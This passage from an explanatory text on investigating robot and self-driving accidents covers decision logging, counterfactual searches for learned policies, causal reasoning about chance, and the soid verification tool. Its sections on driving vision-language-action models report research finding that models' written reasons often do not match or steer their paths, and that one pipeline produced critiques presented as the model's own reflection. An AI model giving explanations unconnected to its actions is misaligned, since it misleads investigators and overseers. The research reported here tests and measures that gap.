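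Newer methods that look for ways to avoid a failure depend on the simulator in the same way. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one that uses a third of its simulated runs to find which features were necessary for the failure and the rest to search for a similar scenario in which the failure doesn't occur. The paper compares it with random search and an earlier method, DeCaF, using budgets of 100 to 400 runs, and concludes that knowing the necessary features leads to more targeted changes. A small change that prevents a simulated crash is a good lead for investigators, but they still have to find out whether it would have worked on the road.

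### What to log for a rerun

Neither forcing a foil nor simulating the scene requires a list of rejected alternatives, but both require enough information to put the planner back in the position it was in:

| Logged item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the planner, the prediction software and the map or planning model | An updated version may choose differently |
| Cost weights, and each option's time, risk and other costs before weighting | A low price on collisions looks the same as a low estimate of risk |
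| Positions and speeds in the seconds before the decision | There is nothing to roll back to |
| Predicted paths of other road users, with probabilities | A misjudged driver looks like a deliberate risk |
| Random seeds | The same inputs may produce another choice |
| The search limit and how far the search got | A faster computer may find a plan that the machine never found |

The weights take up almost no space. If they are fixed in a configuration file, the record of each decision only needs to identify the file's version. If they change with circumstances, for instance when the robot is running late, the record needs to include the values used for that decision.

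If nobody kept the weights, an investigator might try to estimate them from the machine's usual behaviour. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) takes a related approach to explaining how vehicles interact. But such an estimate may fit the behaviour without matching the designer's settings. In the aisle example, if the robot always takes aisle 1 and its risk estimates are known, the investigator can conclude only that *w* is no more than 1,000 seconds.

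Predictions take more space, but storing them is still practical. Three paths for each of 20 vehicles, with 50 points per path and two four-byte coordinates per point, take up 24 kilobytes. IGP2 makes a new plan every two seconds, so a full day of predictions would take up about one gigabyte, which is less than the smallest estimate for TRACE. The operator could instead regenerate the predictions through replay, if it kept the prediction software and all its inputs.

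A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so a log can hold the seed instead of every random number. Investigators can use the seed to reproduce a search that missed a better option by chance. They also need to record the seeds for their own simulations so that others can check the results. Gyevnar and colleagues report using seed 21 and say they confirmed their results with other seeds. Investigators should also test several seeds, because a cause that drops out of the ranking when the seed changes probably doesn't belong in the report.

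## Learned control policies: which inputs or actions would have changed the result

A planner compares several options before it picks one, but many newer robots have no such step. Their neural network turns sensor readings directly into a movement, so anyone who wants to know the alternatives has to compute them afterwards.

Engineers often train these networks by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The robot acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the result. Training gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward, and produces a *policy*, a function that gives an action for every state.

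In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) work with a policy that steers a TurtleBot3, a low-cost research robot. Its main sensor, a LiDAR, measures distances with laser light. The policy takes 183 numbers as input. Of these, 180 are distances, one for every two degrees around the robot, and the other three give the direction and distance of the goal. The policy outputs a speed and a rate of turn. In training, the robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for crashing, with smaller penalties for being far from the goal or very close to an obstacle.

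The layer sizes in the paper imply that the network has about 110,000 weights, none of which stands for "reverse" or "turn right". When the robot turns left, the network has not evaluated and rejected turning right, so a log of rejected alternatives would be empty.

Some learned policies do score their options. A *Q-network* estimates the total future reward from taking each action in a short, fixed list, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Five scores take up 20 bytes, so an operator could easily log them with every decision.

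Networks with continuous outputs, like the TurtleBot's, usually train alongside a second network called a *critic*, which can score any action in any state. The robot doesn't need the critic to drive, but if the developer kept a copy, an investigator could use it after an accident to score the option of reversing. A low score would show that training discouraged reversing, but it wouldn't prove why the robot waited, because the critic plays no part in choosing actions during driving and its estimates may be poor for actions the robot rarely tried in training.

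### The nearest input that changes the action

An investigator can always run the network on altered inputs. The search resembles the one for the refused loan, except that a robot's speed is continuous, so it makes more sense to ask for a range of actions than for one exact value. If *f* is the policy, *x* the actual readings, *x′* the altered ones and *B* the range of actions the questioner had in mind, the search looks for the *x′* that minimises

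λ₁ × miss(*f*(*x′*), *B*) + λ₂ × *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises keeping the old action. It is zero if the new action is in *B* and otherwise grows with the distance to the nearest edge of *B*. The second term is the average change in the readings.

Remman and Lekkas first tried DiCE, an existing program for finding counterfactuals. The robot had a wall on each side and the goal straight ahead, and they asked what would make it reverse. The result looked like noise because DiCE had changed each of the 180 laser distances separately, although neighbouring beams usually hit the same object.

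Their own method changes the surroundings instead. It places imaginary circular and rectangular obstacles around the robot, calculates what the LiDAR would measure, and runs the policy on those measurements. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 random arrangements, keeps the best, and combines and alters them for up to 100 rounds. It rules out any obstacle that overlaps the robot. For the same question, this method put an obstacle in front of the robot.

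The researchers compared the two methods by looking at the plots, without measuring realism numerically, and concede that the comparison may favour their own method. They also tested some of the counterfactuals with real cardboard boxes. For a robot in an empty room with the goal ahead, they print four examples of what would make it reverse, all with an obstacle directly in front of it. When they put a box in one of those positions, the robot began by reversing.

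In the second test, the robot faced a large box and reversed. The researchers wanted to trick it into crashing, so they searched for changes that would make it drive forward. One answer was to add more obstacles in front, which makes little sense as a reason to advance. When they added a small box to the right of the large one, the robot drove forward at first, then shuffled back and forth, turned right and went around both boxes. The search correctly predicted one action, but not the robot's behavior over the next few seconds, which is usually what matters in an accident.

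In both tests, the researchers set the weight on distance to zero, so although the inputs they found change the action, much smaller changes might have done the same.

The third test examined the robot's tendency to turn left. With a simulated box 2.5 metres ahead, the researchers searched for changes that would make it turn right, and all 100 answers placed an obstacle on the left. This is good evidence that left is the robot's default at this box. But the search could only add obstacles, not move the goal or remove the box, so it could not have discovered that a goal slightly further to the right would also have worked. A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable input exists, because that requires a formal proof covering a whole family of situations.

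### States and actions that could have happened

The noisy DiCE result is an *infeasible* state, one that no arrangement of objects could produce. *PACE* (2026) reports the same problem in income data. In 1,000 test cases, searches without feasibility rules changed the model's output more often than the method that enforced them, but many of their answers broke the rules.

Approximating the network with a simpler model can speed up the search. Marfil and colleagues describe a method by Gjærum and others that fits a tree of simple linear formulas to a controller and uses the tree to find an altered state. The method then runs the real controller on that state, which would expose any disagreement between the tree and the controller there. According to Remman and Lekkas, this method can still produce infeasible states when the inputs depend on one another, as a robot's speed and position do.

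The action has to be possible too. The kerb robot needs half a second to engage reverse, so if the altered input causes its network to command full reverse while the robot is rolling forward, the robot can't reverse immediately. An investigator should check the state and the action together, then simulate what the motors would have done.

Infeasible inputs can still be useful for investigating sensor faults, because dust on a LiDAR or a loose cable can produce readings that no real street would. If changing five scattered readings makes the robot stop in a cycle lane, the investigator has found a possible cause, provided the sensor could have failed in that way.

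### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding nearby states. The test case is a five-station simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The policy takes 38 features as input, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and decides how many bikes to move from one station to another. It loses 100 points each time a customer wants a bike and can't get one, and 0.01 points for each bike it moves.

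The first method, GANterfactual-RL, is trained on 500,000 recorded steps. One network turns a state into a similar state where the policy should act differently, while another is trained to distinguish these generated states from real ones. The other three methods are versions of RACCER, from Gajcin and Dusparic's *RACCER* (2023). They search only states that the system can reach by taking actions in the simulator, and favor those that are a few actions away, likely under the policy, and reliably reachable despite chance events. RACCER and RACCER-Advance search forward from the decision. RACCER-Rewind starts several steps earlier and searches for different actions that would have led to a different decision.

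| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14 to 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

Every method found a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 decisions tested. The RACCER states were all plausible because the simulator had produced them. GANterfactual-RL generated some states that broke one of three rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it could hold. The rules don't require the total number of bikes to stay the same, so some of the 82% that passed may also be impossible.

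The researchers counted any change of action as a success. If the policy had sent ten bikes to a station, a state in which it sent nine would count, even though that difference wouldn't help anyone reviewing a shortage. Finding a state that leads to one particular alternative action would probably be harder, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how often the methods would manage it.

RACCER-Rewind addresses the most useful question after an accident, which is what could have gone differently beforehand. Each answer takes a minute or two, which is acceptable in a review that lasts weeks. But the method needs a simulator that can restart from a recorded state, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add that function to theirs.

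This comparison included no users. In the earlier 153-participant study of RACCER, people who had seen its counterfactuals predicted the agent's actions with 76% accuracy.

### A nearby sequence of actions with a better result

The searches so far look for a situation in which the policy would have acted differently. An investigator may instead want to keep the starting situation and find different actions that would have led to a better outcome. Few researchers have tried this for whole sequences of actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only six works that compare what an agent did with a counterfactual sequence.

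Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, do it for continuous actions such as doses and throttle settings. They measure the distance between the actual actions *a* and the alternative actions *a′* as

*D* = Σ |*a*ₜ − *a′*ₜ| ÷ (|*a*ₜ| + δ)

where the sum runs over the time steps *t*, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The aim is to find the sequence with the smallest *D* that earns a higher total reward from the same starting state.

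Their main example is a simulated diabetes patient who receives insulin every three minutes. Over one hour, the total reward for the original doses was 12.8, which mostly reflects how long the patient's blood glucose stayed in a safe range. One alternative set of doses, at a distance of 1.13 from the original, had a reward of 13.7. It also followed a doctor's rule to give 0.03 units whenever glucose was below 100 milligrams per decilitre. Investigators could use similar rules to exclude actions that were illegal or that the machine couldn't perform.

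Dong and colleagues find the alternatives by training a new policy whose reward is the usual total minus a penalty for *D*. They run it ten times from the start of each recorded sequence and count a success if any run beats the original. In Lunar Lander, a standard simulated spacecraft-landing task, the method succeeded for 81% of sequences under one gravity setting and 82% across three settings.

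Those figures look less impressive compared with the baseline, because running the original policy again beat the recorded result for 61% and 50% of the sequences. With ten attempts and only 12 test sequences in each setting, some of the improvements may have little to do with the changed actions. When the researchers required a command of zero at low sideways speeds, the success rate fell to 31% and 42%, below the baseline.

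The distance formula would also work poorly for the kerb robot, because it divides each change by the size of the original action and a waiting robot's speed is zero. If δ is 0.01, reversing at 0.5 metres per second instead of waiting adds 50 to *D* at every step. Slowing from 1 metre per second to 0.5 adds only about 0.5. The search would therefore avoid changing the wait, the action the cyclist is asking about, and change the robot's approach instead. Dividing by the robot's top speed would be fairer.

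"Better" means a higher reward, which might come from a smoother ride that still ends in the same collision. When reviewing an accident, the investigator should replace that condition with the result she cares about, such as the cyclist passing safely.

### Showing people the action not taken

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested whether seeing the outcome of an alternative action helps people understand a policy. They trained three simulated cars to drive on a motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. A Q-network scored five possible actions at each step. The researchers produced each alternative by forcing the car to take the action with the second-highest score, then letting the policy drive for seven steps. A video showed the two versions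 of the car moving apart.

Participants saw four scenes for each car and had to work out which rewards mattered more to it. The first study had 115 participants in four groups:

| What people saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| The car's driving only | 0.31 |
| Driving and the alternative outcome | 0.42 |
| Driving and bars showing the expected reward of each kind | 0.45 |
| Driving, the alternative outcome and the bars | 0.64 |

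A second study, in which 49 people each saw all three kinds of explanation, gave similar results. Amitai and colleagues say that the video and the bars each did better than guessing. However, the sample question in the paper has two answers, so guessing should score about 0.5. Unless the survey offered more options, only the combination did better than guessing.

Combining the video with the bars probably worked because the video shows what would have happened and the bars show the rewards the policy predicted. An accident reviewer needs both, so it makes sense to save the action scores split by type of reward if the network computes them that way. Participants didn't necessarily like the better explanation. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, and in the first, people who saw no explanation were about as satisfied as those who saw one.

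The researchers also found that forcing a single action often made little difference. When they chose scenes by the gap between action scores, the car quickly returned to its original path, and the videos with and without the forced action were almost identical. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second can undo one forced action within a tenth of a second. To learn what reversing out of a cycle lane would have changed, an investigator has to force the whole manoeuvre.

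### The grip that slipped

If chance affects the outcome, new runs of any of these simulations use new random events, so they show what tends to happen after an action rather than what would have happened on that occasion.

Suppose a robot arm can grip parcels quickly or slowly, and a parcel slips with probability 0.4 in a fast grip and 0.1 in a slow one. The arm uses a fast grip and the parcel slips. An investigator wants to know whether it would also have slipped in a slow grip. A fresh simulation gives a probability of 0.1, the ordinary rate for slow grips, because it ignores the fact that this parcel slipped and so may have been unusually slippery.

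One way to use that knowledge is to assume that a single hidden number *U*, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, governs both grips. A low *U* means a slippery parcel. The fast grip slips if *U* is at most 0.4 and the slow one if *U* is at most 0.1. Since the fast grip slipped, *U* must have been somewhere between 0 and 0.4, and the slow grip would have slipped in a quarter of that range:

*P*(*U* ≤ 0.1 | *U* ≤ 0.4) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25%

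The investigator changes the action and holds everything else fixed, as in the causal model of the kerb accident, but here she must first infer the hidden conditions from what happened. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) applies this reasoning to medical decisions and links it to the but-for test in malpractice cases.

The 25% depends on the assumption of a single threshold. Out of 100 parcels, 40 would slip from a fast grip and 10 from a slow one, but those rates don't determine how many parcels are in both groups:

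| Assumption | Parcels that would slip from both grips | Chance that a slow grip would also have slipped |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold governs both | 10 | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |
| The two grips slip for unrelated reasons | 4 | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| No parcel slips from both | 0 | 0 ÷ 40 = 0% |

Testing more parcels would measure the 0.4 and the 0.1 more precisely but would not reveal the overlap, because the arm can grip a parcel only one way on a given occasion. Oberst and Sontag prove that this problem is general. Causal models can make the same predictions for every experiment but imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular case.

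The disagreement matters little here, because a slow grip would have prevented the slip with a probability of at least 75% under either assumption. But if slow grips slipped with probability 0.3, the chance that a slow grip would have held could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. In that case, an expert who told a court that the fast grip probably caused the damage would be relying entirely on an assumption.

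The single threshold is plausible if parcels slip mainly because they are slippery, since a slow grip would then hold every parcel that a fast grip would. It is less plausible if a slow grip gives some parcels time to swing loose.

Accidents usually have more than two possible outcomes, and Oberst and Sontag propose a model for such cases. Each outcome *j* gets a score of log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is its probability and *g*ⱼ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. To ask about another action, the investigator keeps random numbers that would have produced the actual outcome, recalculates the scores with the new action's probabilities, and sees which outcome scores highest. The result can only switch to an outcome whose probability has risen relative to that of the actual one. With two outcomes, this gives the same 25% as the single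 threshold. The rule is sensible, but Oberst and Sontag say that no data can confirm it.

### When the model leaves something out

Oberst and Sontag's own experiment shows how such reasoning can go wrong. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on the records after removing all information about diabetes and blood glucose. The new policy was worse than the original treatment. Yet according to the counterfactual model, it would probably have saved patients who died, who made up 10% of the total.

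One of these patients' charts showed why. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model didn't include glucose levels, so it predicted a quick recovery. Only someone with the full chart could see the mistake. An investigator should likewise check a promising counterfactual against evidence that the robot's model didn't use.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) extends the method to sequences of actions. Its algorithm searches for the best result from changing at most *k* actions while holding chance fixed. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and number of changes left, it compares keeping the actual action with using one change on the best alternative.

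The researchers applied the algorithm to records of 73 people who had up to 20 weekly therapy sessions for depression. The action was the theme of each session. When the algorithm could change the themes of up to three sessions, the expected improvement was small for most patients, but it exceeded 3% for a fifth of them and reached 9.5% for one. The algorithm mainly suggested replacing sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on activity when the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist the researchers consulted found this sensible, though nobody can check whether it would have helped.

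Three changes can alter much of a 20-week course of therapy, but they cover only 0.15 seconds for a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, so investigators would first have to group the robot's decisions into manoeuvres. The method is also likely to miss untried options, because Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude any action that never appears in the data for a given state.

Finding a better sequence of actions afterwards doesn't show that the original decision was a mistake. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even the best possible policy can look poor in retrospect, because it selects actions before the outcomes of chance events are known.

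### What a log can fix

If the operator keeps the inputs, the network's weights and any random seeds, an investigator can reproduce the policy's action and test any number of altered inputs. At ten decisions a second, the TurtleBot's 183 inputs would take up about 0.6 gigabytes a day, and each version of its weights would take up less than half a megabyte. If a robot keeps learning after delivery, the operator has to save a new copy of the weights whenever they change. Some networks keep a memory from one decision to the next, which the log must also include.

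A system should log action scores if its software already computes them. They are the closest thing a learned policy has to a list of rejected alternatives, and they show a reviewer whether the choice was close. Otherwise, the developer can archive the critic with the policy's weights so that a reviewer can compute the scores later.

Seeds reproduce the random choices made by the robot and a simulator, but not how slippery a real parcel was. A log can only reduce that uncertainty by recording more of the conditions. Suppose the gripper had a moisture sensor, which showed that the parcel was wet, and that wet parcels slip from 90% of fast grips and 60% of slow ones. Between 50 and 60 of every 100 wet parcels would then slip from both grips. Given that the fast grip slipped, the chance that a slow one would have slipped too is between 56% and 67%. The moisture reading changes the answer from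 "a slow grip would probably have held" to "it would probably have slipped anyway". The remaining 11-point range can't be narrowed by running more test grips, because they don't reveal how many wet parcels would slip from both.

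## Driving and robot models that write down their reasons

Some newer learned policies, called *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), take in camera images and written instructions and output both words and movements. They write a sentence or two before they act, such as "Nudge left to clear the parked van". These sentences are easy to log and appear to give the reasons that most recorders lack, but an investigator needs to know whether the stated reason determined the movement.

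### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes Nvidia's vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving. In about a tenth of a second, the model processes recent video and the car's motion, writes a short explanation, and outputs a path for the next six seconds. The part that generates the path receives both the explanation and the images, so the images can affect the path directly, not only through the explanation.

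Nvidia added explanations to 700,000 video segments of human driving to train the model to explain its decisions. The labeller first watches only the two seconds of video ending about half a second before the driver does something new, and lists things that might matter, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and picks the driver's decision from a fixed set of options, with at most one for speed and one for steering. The explanation links that decision to things the labeller had already listed, so it can't include events that hadn't happened yet. People label roughly a tenth of the data, and language models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

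Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the model learns to write what an observer would say about a human's driving. This stage of training doesn't check whether the cause it gives also affects the model's own path.

The explanations don't include rejected options. The labelling rules also give priority to the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead rather than the red light beyond it. If the kerb robot had learned from data like this, it might have written "Stop for the approaching van" and left out the cyclist, whether or not it had detected her.

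Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations. Rewarding only their quality raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the explanations matched the driving less closely, with the score for agreement between text and path falling from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that score to 0.85.

Training with explanations improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a version without text. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three points, so that drop could easily be chance.

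### A model that criticises its first plan

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose text sometimes includes a rejected alternative. The model first writes a rough plan for the next 6.4 seconds, made up of timed steps such as "Keep Speed" and "Left Lane Change". It then generates a path, either directly or after writing a critique and a revised plan. In one example, it detects a pedestrian crossing and revises its plan so that the car slows down and waits.

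To make the training data, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model on each scene twice, once with its own plan and once with a plan extracted from the human driver's motion. They kept scenes where the human's plan led to a better path and the model's own path was more than half a metre off. They then gave both plans to a larger model, which wrote up to 80 words on what was wrong with the driving model's plan. They told it not to mention the human's plan, so that the critique would read as the driving model's own reflection.

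The model that wrote the critiques therefore already had the answer and generated a visible reason to support it. If the human slowed down for a different reason, the driving model learned a plausible but wrong one.

The critiques also improved the driving less than the headline results suggest. Without route information, the error of the best predicted path fell from 0.84 metres to 0.77, and the share of paths that hit another road user fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. But when Peng and colleagues made the trained model skip its critiques, the path error was still only 0.79 metres. A version trained on the selected scenes without learning to write critiques also reached 0.79, so most of the improvement probably came from extra training on difficult scenes.

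The model wrote critiques for only 8% to 22% of decisions, depending on the version. For each of the other decisions, the log would contain one plan and no alternatives. Forcing the model to write a critique every time raised the path error to 0.93 metres, which was higher than before it learned to write critiques.

One of the published failures shows how such a log could help. The car is waiting at a junction while another vehicle cuts in ahead. The first plan is to wait about three seconds and then go. The critique is that this would "ignore the red light", so the revised plan is to wait the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver set off after 4.5 seconds, because the other vehicle was the main reason for waiting.

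An investigator could see from the log that the model had a reasonable plan and replaced it. She could then rerun the decision without the critique to check whether the car would have followed the first plan. If the car would have waited just as long, the first plan was not a real alternative to the second.

The written plan clearly affects the path. When the researchers replaced the model's plan with the human's, the path error fell from 0.84 metres to 0.48. They did not run a similar test on the reasons in the critiques.

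### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

One way to test written reasons is to edit the text, keep the images the same, and see whether the car's path changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, calls for tests of this kind. It reports that some designs generate the text and the path separately from the same visual information. Editing the text in those models can't change the path.

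Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models in which the text, or the processing behind it, can reach the path. Because any change of wording might shift the path slightly, they also paraphrased each explanation and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = *D*(path after edit, original path) − *D*(path after paraphrase, original path)

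*D* is the average distance between two paths. The table gives the average effects in metres for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events. The last row shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
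| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank out the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether it had any text than on what the text meant. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning, but the largest effect was about a fifth of that of removing the camera input. Alpamayo-1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test had not. Manalu and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the two models, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and path.

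Blanking out the cameras is a harsh comparison, since a car that loses its camera input should change its path a great deal. A weak response to edited text can also be desirable. If someone replaces "Stop for the pedestrian" with "The road is clear" while the pedestrian is still in view, the car should still stop.

The researchers also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. When AutoVLA's text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 on another. The path matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance.

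That comparison may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their explanations include "nudges" around obstacles, and Nvidia defines one type of nudge as a brief move out of the lane and back. A car that correctly nudges left may not end up on the left, and a bend in the road could carry it to the right. Measuring the car's greatest sideways movement within its lane would be a better test.

### A robot arm that follows its own text

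Text has a much larger effect on some robots. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes out its reasoning before each short series of movements. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. In one run, they left the instruction to turn on the stove unchanged but edited the reasoning to refer to a cream cheese box, and the arm picked up the box.

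Across ten tasks, corrupting only the model's reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. Corrupting the instruction and letting the model reason from it lowered the rate by 85.8 points. Keeping the corrupted instruction but inserting the reasoning the model would have written for the correct one restored 47.8 of those points.

All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the images can't show which task the operator wants. In the other sets of tasks, where the images or the scene narrow down the goal, corrupting the reasoning did less damage. The same may be true of driving, where a red light and a stopped car ahead largely determine the right action without the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also finds that reasoning has a strong effect when the model generates its action from that reasoning.

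### A reason can be right without steering the machine

These tests show whether the text affects the action, but an investigator mainly wants to know whether the text names the real cause. Suppose the kerb robot had written "Waiting for the approaching van". She could rerun the decision with and without the van in the images, and with two different texts. Three invented robots might respond like this:

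| Images | Text supplied | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van present | "Waiting for the van" | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Van present | "The road is clear" | Waits | Crosses | Waits |
| Van removed | "Waiting for the van" | Crosses | Waits | Waits |
| Van removed | "The road is clear" | Crosses | Crosses | Waits |

Robot A ignores the text, but the text is still correct because the robot crosses when the van is removed. Robot B acts on the text, so the investigator also has to find out whether the van made it write that sentence. Robot C waits for some other reason, so its text is wrong. If the investigator only edited the text, A and C would look the same.

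Manalu and colleagues removed objects from the images with software that also erases shadows and reflections, since a leftover glow from a tail light could reveal that a car had been there. Three of the models then wrote new explanations for more than 400 edited examples. None of the new explanations treated the missing object as still there, which is good evidence that the text responds to what the cameras show.

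The path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same. The researchers found such cases by inspection and don't report how common they were.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, instead added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 street scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text responded appropriately in 17% of cases and its path in 15%, but both did so for matching reasons in under 5%. In one scene, the text stated that the car would yield to a cyclist, but the path had the car steer without slowing down.

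Foutter and colleagues trained their own model to keep its text consistent with the scene and the path, and it gave a matching response in 7.6% of cases. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but that means about five scenes instead of three. The hazards were computer-generated, and the same family of AI models both created them and judged the responses.

Agreement between a model's written reason and its planned path doesn't establish that the reason caused the path. The model can compute the path directly from the images and separately write a sentence that happens to fit. Agreement is still worth checking, because if the text states that the car will yield but the planned path has it speeding up, the text is wrong about the action, whatever caused the path.

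### What to keep with the text

Replay requires the inputs, weights and random seeds, as with other learned policies. For a VLA, the inputs include any written instruction or route, and the weights include those of the part that generates the path. The log should also include the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words and movements. Before changing anything, an investigator should check that a replay reproduces the original text and path.

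The log should also record which images each piece of text was based on. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's action depends on its reasoning by stopping the reasoning early and comparing the resulting actions. This dependence was generally weaker when the robot acted without waiting for its latest reasoning, probably because the text described an earlier moment.

Nvidia's speed test of Alpamayo-R1 allows 40 tokens, or pieces of words, per explanation. That is about 200 bytes, so ten explanations a second would use less than 0.2 gigabytes a day. An operator may therefore be tempted to delete the video and keep only the text.

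If nobody has altered the log, the text alone can show that the model produced a particular explanation before it acted, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to invent a different one later. Reviewers can also use the explanation to help choose which object to remove first in a replay.

But without a replay, "Waiting for the approaching van" doesn't establish that the van made the robot wait. The text doesn't mention the cyclist or reversing, but that isn't evidence either way.

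## soid: questioning a vehicle's program after a crash

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that translates a vehicle's program into logic and proves statements about what the program would do in every situation within a chosen range. Replaying a decision with one input changed covers only one altered situation. Searches and simulations try many, but they can miss one in which the vehicle would have acted differently. The title refers to cross-examination, because an investigator can use soid to test questions on a car's software similar to those a lawyer can ask a human driver, such as why she pulled out.

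### Turning a program into a formula

soid combines two established techniques. The first, *symbolic execution*, runs a program with letters in place of some input values. Suppose the kerb robot's program has two rules. The required gap is seven seconds in rain and five otherwise, and the robot crosses if the actual gap is at least that long and waits if it isn't. An ordinary run, with a four-second gap on a dry day, follows one path through these rules. A symbolic run with a gap of *g* and unknown weather splits at each rule and produces four paths:

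| Weather | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | *g* ≥ 7 | Cross |
| Rain | *g* < 7 | Wait |
| Dry | *g* ≥ 5 | Cross |
| Dry | *g* < 5 | Wait |

The four rows, joined by "or", make a formula for everything the program can do.

The second technique, *SMT solving* (satisfiability modulo theories), is a form of automated proof. A solver determines whether any values of a formula's variables make it true and, if so, returns an example. If an investigator asks whether the robot can cross when the gap is between five and six seconds, the solver might return a gap of 5.5 seconds in dry weather. If she asks about gaps under five seconds, it proves that the robot never crosses. It can also prove that the robot never reverses, whatever the gap or weather, because none of the four paths ends in reversing.

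### From a log to a question

The investigator first picks a critical moment from the car's log, such as when it released its brakes. She then writes the logged inputs as a list of equalities. In Judson and colleagues' example, the list includes another car's position and turn signal:

position = 1.376 and signal = right and …

To ask about one alternative, she replaces a value, for instance with position = 1.250. To ask about many, she replaces it with a range:

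1.0 ≤ position ≤ 1.5

She also excludes the original state, so the answer can't rest on what actually happened. If the program stores the position as a 64-bit number, as many programs do, this range contains about two quadrillion positions, too many to replay one by one.

Finally, she names a behaviour, such as "the car moves", and asks whether the car *would* or *might* have done it. For soid, "would" means in all the cases she has allowed and "might" means in at least one. If *S* stands for the allowed situations, *P* for the program's formula and *B* for the behaviour, the solver checks one of these:

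- would: whenever *S* and *P* are true, *B* is true
- might: some values make *S*, *P* and *B* all true

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Would the car have moved? | A proof covering every case | A case in which it stays still |
| Might the car have moved? | A case in which it moves | A proof that it never does |

The investigator adds each answer to a list of established facts and uses it to choose the next question. She decides when to stop asking and what the facts imply about blame.

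The answers depend heavily on the range the investigator chooses. Lewis's "would" concerns the possible worlds most like ours, but soid has no measure of likeness and relies on the investigator to set sensible limits. A car that always moves when the position is between 1.0 and 1.5 might stop at 1.6. A single odd case is also enough for soid to answer yes to a "might" question, so the investigator may need to narrow the range and ask again to find out whether the case is typical.

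Contradictory conditions can also produce misleading answers. If no state can satisfy them, the answer to every "would" question is yes, because there are no exceptions. Asking the matching "might" question reveals the mistake, because its answer will be no.

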